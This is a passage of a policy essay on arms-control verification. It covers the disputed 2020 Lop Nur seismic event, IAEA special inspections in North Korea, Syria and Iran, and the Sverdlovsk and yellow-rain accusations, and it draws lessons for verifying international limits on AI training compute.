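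The station belongs to the international network, so the organisation could check. A second statement, CTBTO (2026), confirmed that the network had recorded two very small events at that time, twelve seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the organisation could not determine their cause with confidence from this data alone. The two statements are consistent, because nothing in the recording identified the events as a nuclear explosion, but journalists could easily have read the second as a retreat from the first. The coordinates given for the two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart, which fits poorly with Yeaw's description of a single explosion, although locations for such faint events are uncertain.

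The magnitude 2.75 tremor was tiny compared with earlier nuclear tests at Lop Nur. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the ten documented tests there between 1990 and 1996. Even the weakest of these produced seismic waves about 140 times as large as the tremor's.

The most useful independent opinion came from NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, which Liang quotes. It found a small signal from the region at the right time. The compressional waves, which push and pull the ground along their path, were strong compared with the shear waves, which shake it sideways. Explosions often look like this, but earthquakes sometimes do too, especially when analysts have only one good station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge, and could not locate the source precisely.

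The wave pattern is more probable if there was an explosion than if there was an earthquake, but perhaps not by much. If it is three times as probable (a likelihood ratio of three), an analyst who had put the chance of a test at 20 per cent should raise that estimate to about 43 per cent. That would justify an inspection but would not come close to justifying a finding that a test took place. Yeaw's near-certainty would require a much larger likelihood ratio or classified evidence that he did not present.

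Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, lists three possibilities that remained after the organisation's first reply: the event was too weak for the network to detect, the analysts in Vienna missed it, or there was no event. He searched for small events with cross-correlation, which compares waveforms to find similar signals. The organisation's second statement makes it much less likely that there were no tremors, but it does not settle whether either tremor was caused by a bomb.

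Satellite images have also been part of the debate. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by Rodgers and Bermudez, examines images of the site, where China had resumed drilling and construction in recent years. Such images can show that people are working at a test site, but a state might dig the same tunnels for experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. Pictures of a data centre's cooling towers have the same weakness, since they can show that the facility is running but not what it is computing.

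China said the accusation was completely groundless and called it a pretext for resuming American tests. The denial is weak evidence, since China would have denied a real test too. The complaint about motive deserves more attention, because President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this immediately before he made the charge. Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization* reports that Yeaw later argued at a military symposium that the suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations to test. The United States may be right and still have a motive to exaggerate its confidence. It was using a disputed finding to justify a response that could end three decades of restraint, before any neutral body had a chance to examine the site.

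### Would an inspection have settled it?

If the treaty had been in force in 2020, the United States could have based a request on the Kazakh recording and its own intelligence. It probably would not have won the 30 votes it needed, because the two tremors were faint and experts disagreed about their cause. Under a red-light rule, the same evidence would probably have been enough.

Inspectors on the ground could have learned far more than seismologists. Chalmers and Wingo report that an inspection would very likely find evidence of a nuclear explosion above about 100 tons. They also cite a British view that no remote method can show unambiguously that an underground event was a nuclear explosion. So if China had tested a device of several hundred tons in a cavity, inspectors would have had a good chance of finding evidence that seismic data could not provide. They might also have missed a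 much smaller experiment.

Missing a small test would matter less than missing a large one. According to the National Academies report that Liang cites, explosions below 100 tons are useful for safety tests and simple low-yield devices, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton can help a state improve its weapon designs. Some small violations may also be accidental. Chalmers and Wingo mention declassified American intelligence about a Chinese experiment in 1993 that went out of control. Similarly, a training run could exceed its limit because an engineer restarted it after a crash and miscounted the operations. An agreement should allow for that explanation.

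The delay in this case is a bigger problem. The United States made its accusation more than five and a half years after the tremor, and Yeaw said he had looked at additional data since the event. Deadlines of hours and days do not help if analysts recognise the signal only years later. But the monitoring organisation stores its raw data, so its analysts could use the recordings to test the American claim in 2026. An AI inspectorate would need a similar archive of power readings and chip logs, kept for years and open to both sides, because methods for recognising a training run will also improve.

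### Calibration after the accusation

On 30 September 2026, almost eight months after DiNanno's speech, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). The experiment was meant to help detect the kind of testing that China is alleged to be doing in secret (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026).

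The order of events weakened the accusation, because a sceptic can reasonably ask how Yeaw could be nearly certain about a decoupled explosion if his government still needed experiments to learn to recognise one. This does not prove that the earlier analysis was wrong, since governments routinely try to improve methods that already work. But an explosion in an American tunnel can't show exactly how the rock at Lop Nur transmits waves, as the invented example of the two test sites illustrates.

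The two governments have discussed better remedies. Kommersant's *WSJ*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report from September 2026, describes confidential talks in which American officials proposed placing radiation sensors and seismic instruments and pressed China to answer the accusation. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was also pushing for such visits in October. Sensors near the test site would greatly reduce the uncertainty about future tremors but could do little to resolve it for the 2020 tremor. The leaders' summit in November produced a promise of dialogue on nuclear risks but no new arms control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026).

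The 1996 treaty contains a more modest remedy, under which members would voluntarily notify one another of chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more, such as large mining blasts, and could invite visitors to the sites. This would prevent some misunderstandings and help calibrate the seismic stations with explosions of known size. Scientists did much of the technical work before governments were ready to agree. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the treaty's monitoring system. Daley considers the group a useful model for AI but far too slow.

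For AI training, the equivalent of a known explosion is a declared run whose size both sides have verified from the developer's records. Foreign analysts would estimate its FLOP from its power use, heat and number of chips, and compare the result with the verified figure. They would need to repeat this in each country and with each main type of chip. A formula fitted to American data centres could overstate the compute of a Chinese one whose chips use more electricity per operation, just as the wrong value of *a* exaggerates the yield of a bomb. Until the parties have made these comparisons, an outside estimate slightly above the limit should justify a question but not an accusation.

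### A margin above the limit

Even a well-calibrated instrument has some random error, which can make a test just inside the limit look like a violation. In another version of the example with the invented 100-kiloton limit, the accuser has the right formula, but its magnitudes have a typical random error (one standard deviation) of 0.1, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.33 in yield. A state conducts twenty tests of exactly 100 kilotons, all of them legal. The chance that the accuser sees a violation depends on the yield estimate at which it decides to act.

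| Estimate that prompts action | Chance of a false alarm for one test | Chance of at least one false alarm in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilotons | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 150 kilotons | 8% | 81% |
| 200 kilotons | 0.8% | 15% |

An accuser who acts on any estimate above the limit will almost certainly accuse an innocent state. Even with a margin of 50 per cent, an accuser who looks only at the highest estimate will probably do so within twenty tests. The accuser should look at the whole series instead, because a state that complied by testing at the limit would produce twenty estimates scattered evenly around 100 kilotons.

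The margin lets some violations go unchallenged, including half of all tests at exactly 200 kilotons if the accuser acts only on estimates above that figure. How much this matters depends on what a state gains by exceeding the limit, and for AI nobody can be sure that a run of twice the permitted size is harmless. The parties could therefore set the legal limit somewhat below the level they fear. A run above the limit would still be illegal, and a developer's own logs could prove it, but an outside estimate would have to exceed the limit by a published margin before anybody acted on that estimate alone.

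The margin should also depend on the action that the estimate would justify. The parties might allow questions about any estimate above 10²⁴ FLOP, inspections when the estimate exceeds the limit by more than the typical error, and penalties only after inspectors have seen the records. The typical error will depend on the method, and estimates of training compute can be much rougher than the seismic ones in this example. Rules about chips need a much smaller margin because inspectors inside a building can count the chips.

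## North Korea, Syria and Iran before the International Atomic Energy Agency

Inspectors who count chips would do much the same job as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has counted uranium and plutonium for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each signs a safeguards agreement that lets the Agency check that none of its nuclear material has been used in a bomb. The Agency's Director General reports to a Board of Governors of 35 states, which decides whether a government has complied. In North Korea, Syria and Iran, inspectors found traces of plutonium or uranium that the government's declarations did not explain, and the Agency had to work out how much it could demand based on that discrepancy.

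### From bookkeeping to special inspections

The Agency's least intrusive tool is material accounting. A government reports how much uranium and plutonium each facility holds, and inspectors compare the books with their own measurements. For any period, the calculation is

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The gap between the plutonium a plant records and the amount it measures should be zero but rarely is, because every measurement has an error. If a plant handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, its books could be wrong by 10 kilograms without any theft. The Agency treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. A gap is therefore a reason to ask questions, but balanced books do not prove that nothing is missing. An AI inspectorate could keep similar accounts of chip time and would have the same difficulty.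 At a site with 10,000 H100s, a 4 per cent error in one month's accounts, equal to a little over a day of the whole site's computing, could hide a forbidden run.

In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium, some about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes (variants of an element with different atomic weights) shows whether uranium is natural, enriched or depleted, and the chemical form can show whether someone has processed it. In 1995, Gualtieri and colleagues wrote that the Agency could take samples only at specified places inside declared facilities, to confirm what the government had reported.

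Neither method covered buildings that a government had not declared. In the 1980s, Iraq enriched uranium in secret while inspectors watched its declared facilities, and the Agency learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The Board responded with the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose to sign. It approved the text in May 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*.

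The Protocol gives inspectors complementary access, meaning short visits beyond the routine ones, usually at 24 hours' notice. The Agency can use these visits to resolve a question or an inconsistency in a state's declarations, and can ask to take samples at any location it names. It must normally let the government explain an inconsistency before visiting, and in every case before drawing conclusions.

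Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the Agency investigates suspect sites much more often in states with an Additional Protocol, because the political bar for doing so is much lower. He also finds no known major inspection failure in states that apply the Protocol, whereas the older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. This record is encouraging, but it would not include a secret programme that nobody has discovered.

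The most intrusive tool is the special inspection, which has been part of the standard safeguards agreement since 1971.

| Tool | Where it applies | What the Agency needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Material accounting | Declared facilities | Nothing, because it is routine |
| Environmental samples | Places where inspectors already have access | A right of entry on other grounds |
| Complementary access | Declared sites and, for sampling, any location the Agency names | A Protocol, and usually a question or inconsistency |
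| Special inspection | Information and places beyond the routine ones, including undeclared sites | A judgment that its information is inadequate |

### A test of what the Agency knows

The standard agreement allows a special inspection if the Agency considers that the information it has, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". The Agency does not have to find that the state has violated the agreement.

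Suppose a government declares that it separated one batch of plutonium, but the samples point to three. The inspectors might think there is an 80 per cent chance that careless record-keeping explains the difference. That evidence would not prove a violation, and they might not even call it suspicious. But they still cannot certify how much plutonium the country has, so the test for a special inspection is met. The Agency can request one without alleging a violation, whereas a state that demands a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention has to name the provisions it thinks its rival has violated. This gives the government a way to agree to a special inspection without losing face.

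The weakness is that the Agency must consult the government and get its agreement before visiting. According to Gualtieri and colleagues, past consultations about wider access had got inspectors only into areas the state agreed to open. If a government refuses, the Board can declare that access is "essential and urgent", and continued refusal then breaches the safeguards agreement. The Board can also report a state to the UN Security Council if the Agency cannot rule out that nuclear material has gone into weapons.

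The Board can therefore go from the trigger to a finding without proof that a bomb programme exists. This is hard on a state that has genuinely lost its records, but no other arrangement is workable when the state holds all the evidence. An AI agreement that made withholding a data centre's logs a violation would rest on the same reasoning.

### North Korea's mismatched plutonium

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not take effect until April 1992. In its first declaration, it reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the building where the separation had taken place.

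The samples could be dated because one isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so any that is present later has built up since. If t is the number of years since separation, then, ignoring the much slower decay of americium,

americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio is about 0.05 after one year, 0.10 after two and 0.16 after three. A single reading can mislead because an even mixture of one-year-old and three-year-old plutonium looks almost exactly like two-year-old plutonium. But one operation cannot produce samples of clearly different ages. The results from Yongbyon pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The isotopes in the waste also did not match those in the plutonium North Korea had shown inspectors, which suggested there was more plutonium somewhere.

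The samples showed that the declared history was wrong, but not by how much. Ninety grams is about a hundredth of the amount the Agency treats as enough for a bomb. The traces could have come from a few more experiments of that size or from a much larger effort. Gualtieri and colleagues note that the CIA believed North Korea had probably separated enough plutonium for one or two weapons.

The best way to find out was to examine the waste, which shows how much fuel an operator has dissolved. American satellite images showed two undeclared sites near Yongbyon that looked like waste stores. Images taken over several years showed that workers had covered the lower level of one building with earth and landscaped the other site. When inspectors visited the building in 1992, they saw only one storey. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the Director General, formally requested a special inspection of both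 sites. North Korea replied that they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme.

The United States then showed the Board the satellite images in a closed session, so members could judge the evidence themselves instead of relying on a summary. The Agency used the images to decide where to look, but it justified its request with its own samples. The samples made it harder for North Korea to dismiss the request as American espionage, though it still did.

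The Board declared access essential and urgent and gave North Korea a month to grant it. On 12 March, before the month was up, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, which requires three months' notice. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement by 28 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council. The Board also found that the Agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, but it did not claim that North Korea had a bomb. It had strong evidence for this limited finding, and governments that would have disagreed about whether North Korea had a bomb could vote for it.

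The procedure worked well up to the finding but badly afterwards. The Security Council asked North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty a day before it took effect, and a 1994 agreement with the United States froze the reactor but delayed inspection of North Korea's past nuclear activities for years. The inspectors never settled how much plutonium North Korea had made. The country left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An unexplained discrepancy can justify access without an accusation, but it gives a government no reason to grant access if refusal has few consequences.

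### The bombed building at Dair Alzour

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria, at a site that the Agency calls Dair Alzour. Syria cleared the wreckage, levelled the ground and put up a new building there. The United States published its intelligence only in April 2008, when it released photographs apparently taken inside the original building and said that North Korea had helped Syria build a reactor there. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix, objected to the bombing and to the fact that nobody had given the Agency the information in time to check it.

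Syria allowed inspectors into the site once, in June 2008. Their samples contained a significant number of particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria denied that the building had been nuclear and suggested that the uranium had come from the Israeli missiles. Uranium munitions use depleted uranium, which contains roughly 0.2 to 0.3 per cent uranium-235, compared with 0.7 per cent in natural uranium. The Agency also considered the shape and chemistry of the particles and judged Syria's explanation improbable.

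The particles made a reactor much more likely but did not prove there had been one, because people can handle uranium for other reasons. Syria refused further visits to the site and to three other places that the Agency thought were connected with it. Syria had no Additional Protocol in force, so the Agency could not insist on complementary access, and the remaining option was a special inspection. Heinonen, who had stepped down as head of the Agency's inspectorate a few months earlier, argued in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (2010) that the circumstances clearly called for one and that the Agency's reluctance called its own authority into question.

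The Agency was understandably reluctant to request a special inspection in Syria. Syria would probably have refused, and a second refusal after North Korea's would have shown how little the Agency could do about it. But avoiding the request also did harm. Syria never had to choose between opening the sites and openly breaching its agreement, and special inspections came to look even more exceptional. Governments have let challenge inspections for chemical weapons come to look exceptional in the same way, by not requesting them.

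In May 2011 a new Director General, Yukiya Amano, used evidence the Agency already had to conclude that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. He relied on the particles, the building's size and layout, and its cooling arrangements, which included a river pumping station large enough to serve a reactor. In June the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

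Seventeen is fewer than half of the Board's members. Some governments may have thought "very likely" too weak, while others may have seen no point in condemning Syria over a building that no longer existed. The finding was easier to support because it concerned a failure to declare a reactor. The Agency would have needed much more evidence to show that Syria meant to make bombs with it.

The three other places remained closed to the Agency for years. It was able to take samples there in 2024, and in September 2025, after Assad's government had fallen, it reported finding many particles of processed natural uranium at one of them. Some of the particles were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step in making reactor fuel. Syria's new government said it had no information to explain them and let the inspectors return.

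That was 17 years after the air strike. Syria had removed the building from Dair Alzour in a few weeks, but some particles remained at places connected with it. An AI inspectorate could not count on similar evidence, because a training run leaves no such residue in a data centre.

### Iran and the charge of forgery

Much of the Agency's information about Iran came from other states' intelligence services. In 2005 the United States showed the Agency files that it said came from an Iranian laptop. They described explosives tests, work on converting uranium, and the redesign of a missile's nose to carry what looked like a nuclear warhead. Iran has said for two decades that the documents are forgeries. The United States did not at first allow the Agency to give Iran copies of many of them, so Iran could fairly complain that it had to answer charges without seeing the evidence. ElBaradei made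 the same complaint.

The Agency compared the files with information from other governments, procurement records, interviews and its inspectors' observations. By November 2011 it had material from more than ten states and judged it credible overall, partly because the sources agreed about people, organisations and dates. Iran had confirmed some of the names and places but denied that the work was nuclear. Agreement among sources is weaker evidence when intelligence services share information, because they can all repeat the same mistake. The Agency knew of this danger because it had shown in 2003 that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium were crude fakes.

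In December 2015 the Agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. It found that some activities had continued afterwards but had no credible indications of any after 2009. The Board closed the file as part of the nuclear deal Iran had reached with six powers that year.

Israel reopened the question in 2018 by announcing that its agents had taken an archive of nuclear files from a warehouse in Tehran. It later named a second warehouse, in the city's Turquzabad district. Iran dismissed both claims. The Agency did not take a position on the archive as a whole, but it used complementary access to visit Turquzabad in early 2019, and the samples it took there contained particles of processed uranium.

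In January 2020 the Agency asked to visit two more places. Iran refused for months, arguing in part that the Agency was relying on fabricated intelligence, and in June the Board called on it to comply. The two sides reached an agreement on 26 August. In a statement quoted by Crisis Group, Director General Rafael Grossi reported that inspectors had since taken samples at one location and would visit the other later in September. The inspectors found processed uranium at both. One was Varamin, where Iran had demolished most of the buildings in 2004, so the traces had survived for 16 years.

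A calculation with invented figures shows how much a sample can do for a disputed document. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a file is genuine or forged. If it is genuine, there is a 60 per cent chance of finding processed uranium at the place it names. If a forger picked the place at random, the chance is 2 per cent. After a positive sample, the probability that the file is genuine rises from 50 to 97 per cent:

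(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.97

However, a forger who knew about a real uranium site could include it in a false document to make the rest believable, and the sample would then confirm only the location. Iran would still have to explain the uranium, whoever wrote the document, so the charge of forgery matters much less once the inspectors have their own result. Someone could still have planted the particles, and Iran has suggested sabotage.

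Baker describes this as the normal method for undeclared sites, in which states volunteer tips and the Agency combines them with its own limited information before it investigates. An AI inspectorate should also treat a foreign intelligence file as a reason to investigate, but base its findings on what it can check itself. It should insist on permission to show the accused state as much of the file as possible.

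The visits were possible only because Iran was applying the Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021, and the Agency has had no complementary access there since, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Drafters of an AI agreement can put visits to undeclared sites in the main text, so that a state cannot drop them without leaving the agreement.

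### The finding of June 2025

By June 2025 the Agency had been asking for years about three undeclared sites: Varamin, Turquzabad and Marivan. Grossi told the Board that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for the uranium particles found there, as UN News (2025) reported. He concluded that the sites had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s and used undeclared material. He could not say whether that material was still outside the Agency's control.

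On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The resolution, as reproduced by the IAEA, cites Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and on time over undeclared material and activities. The Board added that the Agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. As in North Korea's case, the Board based its finding on a failure to explain and did not conclude that the country was building a weapon.

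Iran's ambassador to the Agency, Najafi (2026), argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that this is not enough. He said that Article XII.C of the Agency's Statute requires "credible and verifiable evidence" of a breach, and that the Agency has never reported the diversion of even a gram. He is right that the Agency has reported no diversion, but Article XII.C sets no standard of proof. It requires the Board to act on non-compliance that it finds to have occurred. Iran's own safeguards agreement also lets the Board act when the Agency cannot rule out diversion, even if none has been reported.

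His complaint about the closed file is stronger. A government that has settled its past with the inspectors will reasonably expect the matter to stay settled, and if it is reopened, the government will have less reason to settle next time. But the particles from Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan were evidence that the Agency did not have in 2015. An AI agreement could allow a closed case to be reopened only on new evidence.

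### Inspections after the attacks

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the vote, and the United States joined on 22 June. Israel had almost certainly planned the attack before the vote, so the Board's finding did not cause it, but the timing let Iran present the inspectors as accomplices. The Agency halted its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw its staff. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. An agreement on how to resume inspections, reached in Cairo in September, lasted until November, when Iran declared it over.

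The attacks also left the Agency knowing much less about Iran's nuclear programme. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* noted that, by the Agency's yardstick, this would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. A year later the Agency could not account for the uranium. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, but inspectors could not enter to check whether it was still there.

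This is a problem for the Protective Actions in the draft by Scher and colleagues. An air strike on a suspected data centre would probably end inspections across the country, and any surviving chips would then be easier to hide. The strike might still be worth it if a dangerous run were about to finish. But the attacker would lose much of its future evidence, and the draft's test of "credible evidence" does not account for that loss.

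The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped completely. In June, Grossi told the Board that inspectors had just returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant but had visited no other declared facility since his previous report (IAEA, 2026). The Agency could not meet its obligations anywhere else in Iran.

Najafi said that Iran had not suspended its obligations but could not perform them, because nobody can give inspectors safe access to bombed sites that are under threat of further attack. He noted that the Agency had withdrawn its own staff for safety reasons. The argument is serious for the seven bombed facilities that held nuclear material, a situation the Agency calls unprecedented, but weaker for the rest of the programme. The IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not touch, and in the three months before its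 June 2026 report it had access only to those at Bushehr. Iran had also failed to send a written account of its uranium, which does not require entering damaged tunnels.

The Agency's Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council but sets no deadline. The Board put off the report at five meetings to give Iran time to change course, according to the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by Britain, France, Germany and the United States. The four governments concluded that waiting had brought no improvement. That claim is hard to test because two of the Board's meetings followed a new war. On 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding of non-compliance, the Board voted to report Iran by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions.

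The last such report, in 2006, led the Security Council to demand that Iran halt some of its nuclear activities, and then to impose sanctions when it refused. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains that the Council is unlikely to act this way again, because Russia and China voted against the new report and can veto any action. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article, therefore questions whether the referral will have any effect. If the drafters of an AI agreement want a finding to have consequences, they need to set a date for the report and choose a recipient whose action the accused state's allies cannot block.

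In a 13 November report, the Agency still could not conclude that Iran had diverted none of its declared material. Grossi proposed a gradual return to inspections, starting with technical steps that might rebuild some confidence, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Two days later, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

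## Sverdlovsk, yellow rain, Iraq and the 9M729 missile

In Iran, the Agency could check other governments' intelligence against samples that its own inspectors had taken. Often no such independent check is available. Between 1980 and 2019 the United States made four serious accusations that relied mainly on its own intelligence. It was right about an anthrax leak in the Soviet Union and almost certainly right about a Russian cruise missile. It was wrong about Iraq and probably wrong about toxin attacks in Southeast Asia. American officials sounded very sure each time, so their confidence did little to help others judge which accusations were true.

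### Anthrax downwind of a military laboratory

In the spring of 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Anthrax mainly infects livestock, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies believed that a military microbiology facility had accidentally released spores into the air. If the facility was making weapons, the Soviet Union was violating the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. *Arms Control and Verification* (Chayes, 2021) explains that remote sensors could not reveal what a laboratory contained, and that East and West could not agree on inspections.

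The American case in 1980 was circumstantial and relied heavily on second-hand reports and the presence of a military laboratory in the city. The Soviet explanation, infected meat, was believable because anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before 1917 and animals had died south of the city that spring. Autopsies could have distinguished the two explanations, since inhaled spores and infected meat damage different organs, but the KGB confiscated the hospital records.

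In 1988 Soviet physicians described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, at meetings in the United States. Four scientists who attended, and who later helped disprove this account, found it plausible but wanted more evidence. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and the head of his own committee on biological and chemical disarmament soon expressed doubt.

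Independent scientists reached the city the following month. Local pathologists had kept notes on 42 autopsies, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores, according to *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993). To trace the spores, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues worked from a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They also copied names from gravestones and asked relatives where each patient had been before falling ill (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994).

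Investigators knew where 66 patients, some of them survivors, lived and worked, and mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Fifty-seven were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked elsewhere but lived in the strip. Five men who neither lived nor regularly worked in that part of the city had attended army reserve classes there, which began on Monday 2 April. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

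Airport weather records from an American archive showed that the wind blew along this line for most of 2 April, but in fewer than 2 per cent of the readings for the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days after 2 April. If meat had caused the outbreak, the position of the strip, the reservists, the villages and the date would all be coincidences. Matthew Meselson called the result "definitive proof" in The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

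The map proved that there had been a leak, but the United States had also charged that the plant was mass-producing anthrax. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that could have come from a weapons plant or a small experiment. Officials at the facility said they had been developing a vaccine, and the map could not disprove this. Evidence about the plant's purpose came from senior defectors, who described an enormous weapons programme. One of them, Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the civilian part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

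The truth about Sverdlovsk took more than thirteen years to emerge, and the Soviet Union faced no penalty in that time. Investigators were still able to establish it without entering the laboratory, because gravestones, relatives' memories and weather data remained after the KGB had confiscated other evidence. Investigators of a hidden data centre should likewise look for records that its operator does not control, such as those held by the electricity grid and building contractors. These might show when the site was running, though not what it computed.

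### Toxins or bee droppings

On 13 September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced in Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. He accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Laos and Cambodia with mycotoxins, poisons made by moulds. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft spraying a yellow liquid that pattered on roofs like rain, after which people vomited blood and died. By the end of 1981 the reports from Laos added up to 260 attacks and at least 6,500 deaths.

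The physical evidence was mainly a sample of leaves and stems from Cambodia. Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota, had found three mycotoxins in it and none in a control sample from outside the alleged attack zone. Laboratories eventually reported traces in six environmental samples and in the blood, urine or tissue of 20 people, according to *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001). A February 1982 intelligence estimate conceded that the evidence of the Soviet role was not scientific proof but called the case "thoroughly convincing".

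The weakest part of the case was the controls, meaning samples from people and places that nobody had attacked. If a laboratory finds a toxin in a tenth of its samples from alleged victims and equally often in people who were never near an attack, the likelihood ratio is one and the finding is not evidence of an attack. If it finds the toxin in only one in a thousand unexposed people, the ratio is a hundred. Mirocha had analysed more than 250 control samples, but only a few of the results became public. The government also never established that the people who supplied control samples ate the same food as the alleged victims, although mouldy grain could explain the toxins. In 1982 Canadian military scientists found mycotoxins in 5 of 270 Thais who had reported no attack.

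Other laboratories could not reproduce the findings. A US Army laboratory tested more than 80 environmental samples and found no mycotoxins. British scientists found none in about 70 samples, even in portions of material that Mirocha had reported as positive. Defenders of the charge replied that most of these samples had been stored for months, and an American naval researcher found that the toxins disappear from leaf surfaces in less than a week. This makes the negative results less conclusive, but it is not evidence that the positive results were correct.

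The British scientists also noticed that the yellow spots were mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviets had added it so that the toxins would lodge in the lungs, and one called the mixture "very clever". Meselson read the transcripts of their briefings and began to investigate. The pollen came from local plants that bees visit, the grains were hollow as if something had digested them, and neighbouring spots on one leaf contained different kinds of pollen. In 1984 he and two bee specialists watched swarms in Thailand fly out to defecate together, covering an acre or more with yellow spots. The bees flew so high that people on the ground could hardly see them.

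The interviews were also weak evidence. Nearly all the Laotian accounts came from two camps run by former officers of a Hmong army that the CIA had supported. Hmong leaders chose many of the witnesses, and the American interviewers assumed in their questions that attacks had taken place. The anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin examined the records of 217 interviews and found that 8 per cent of the refugees had reported bloody vomiting and that only five people had described the full set of symptoms in Haig's report. A State and Defense Department team that questioned some of the same refugees again found little or no confirmation.

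The claim about mycotoxins looks mistaken, but it is harder to rule out chemical attacks altogether. Bee droppings do not explain why the reports of attacks matched independent intelligence about military operations so well, or why they dropped sharply in 1983. Meselson's answer was that reports came in when American officials were there to collect them. Many military analysts thought at the time that someone was using some chemical in Laos and Cambodia, and Tucker considers an unknown irritant possible.

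Laos and Vietnam refused to let a UN expert group visit the alleged attack sites, and in December 1982 the group reported that it could neither prove nor dismiss the allegations. American officials insisted that they had compelling secret evidence but would not release it, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which studies arms control, advised readers to ignore such claims. The affair damaged the credibility of the United States. If the Hmong were attacked with some other chemical, it also did them a disservice, because experts spent years arguing about the wrong poison.

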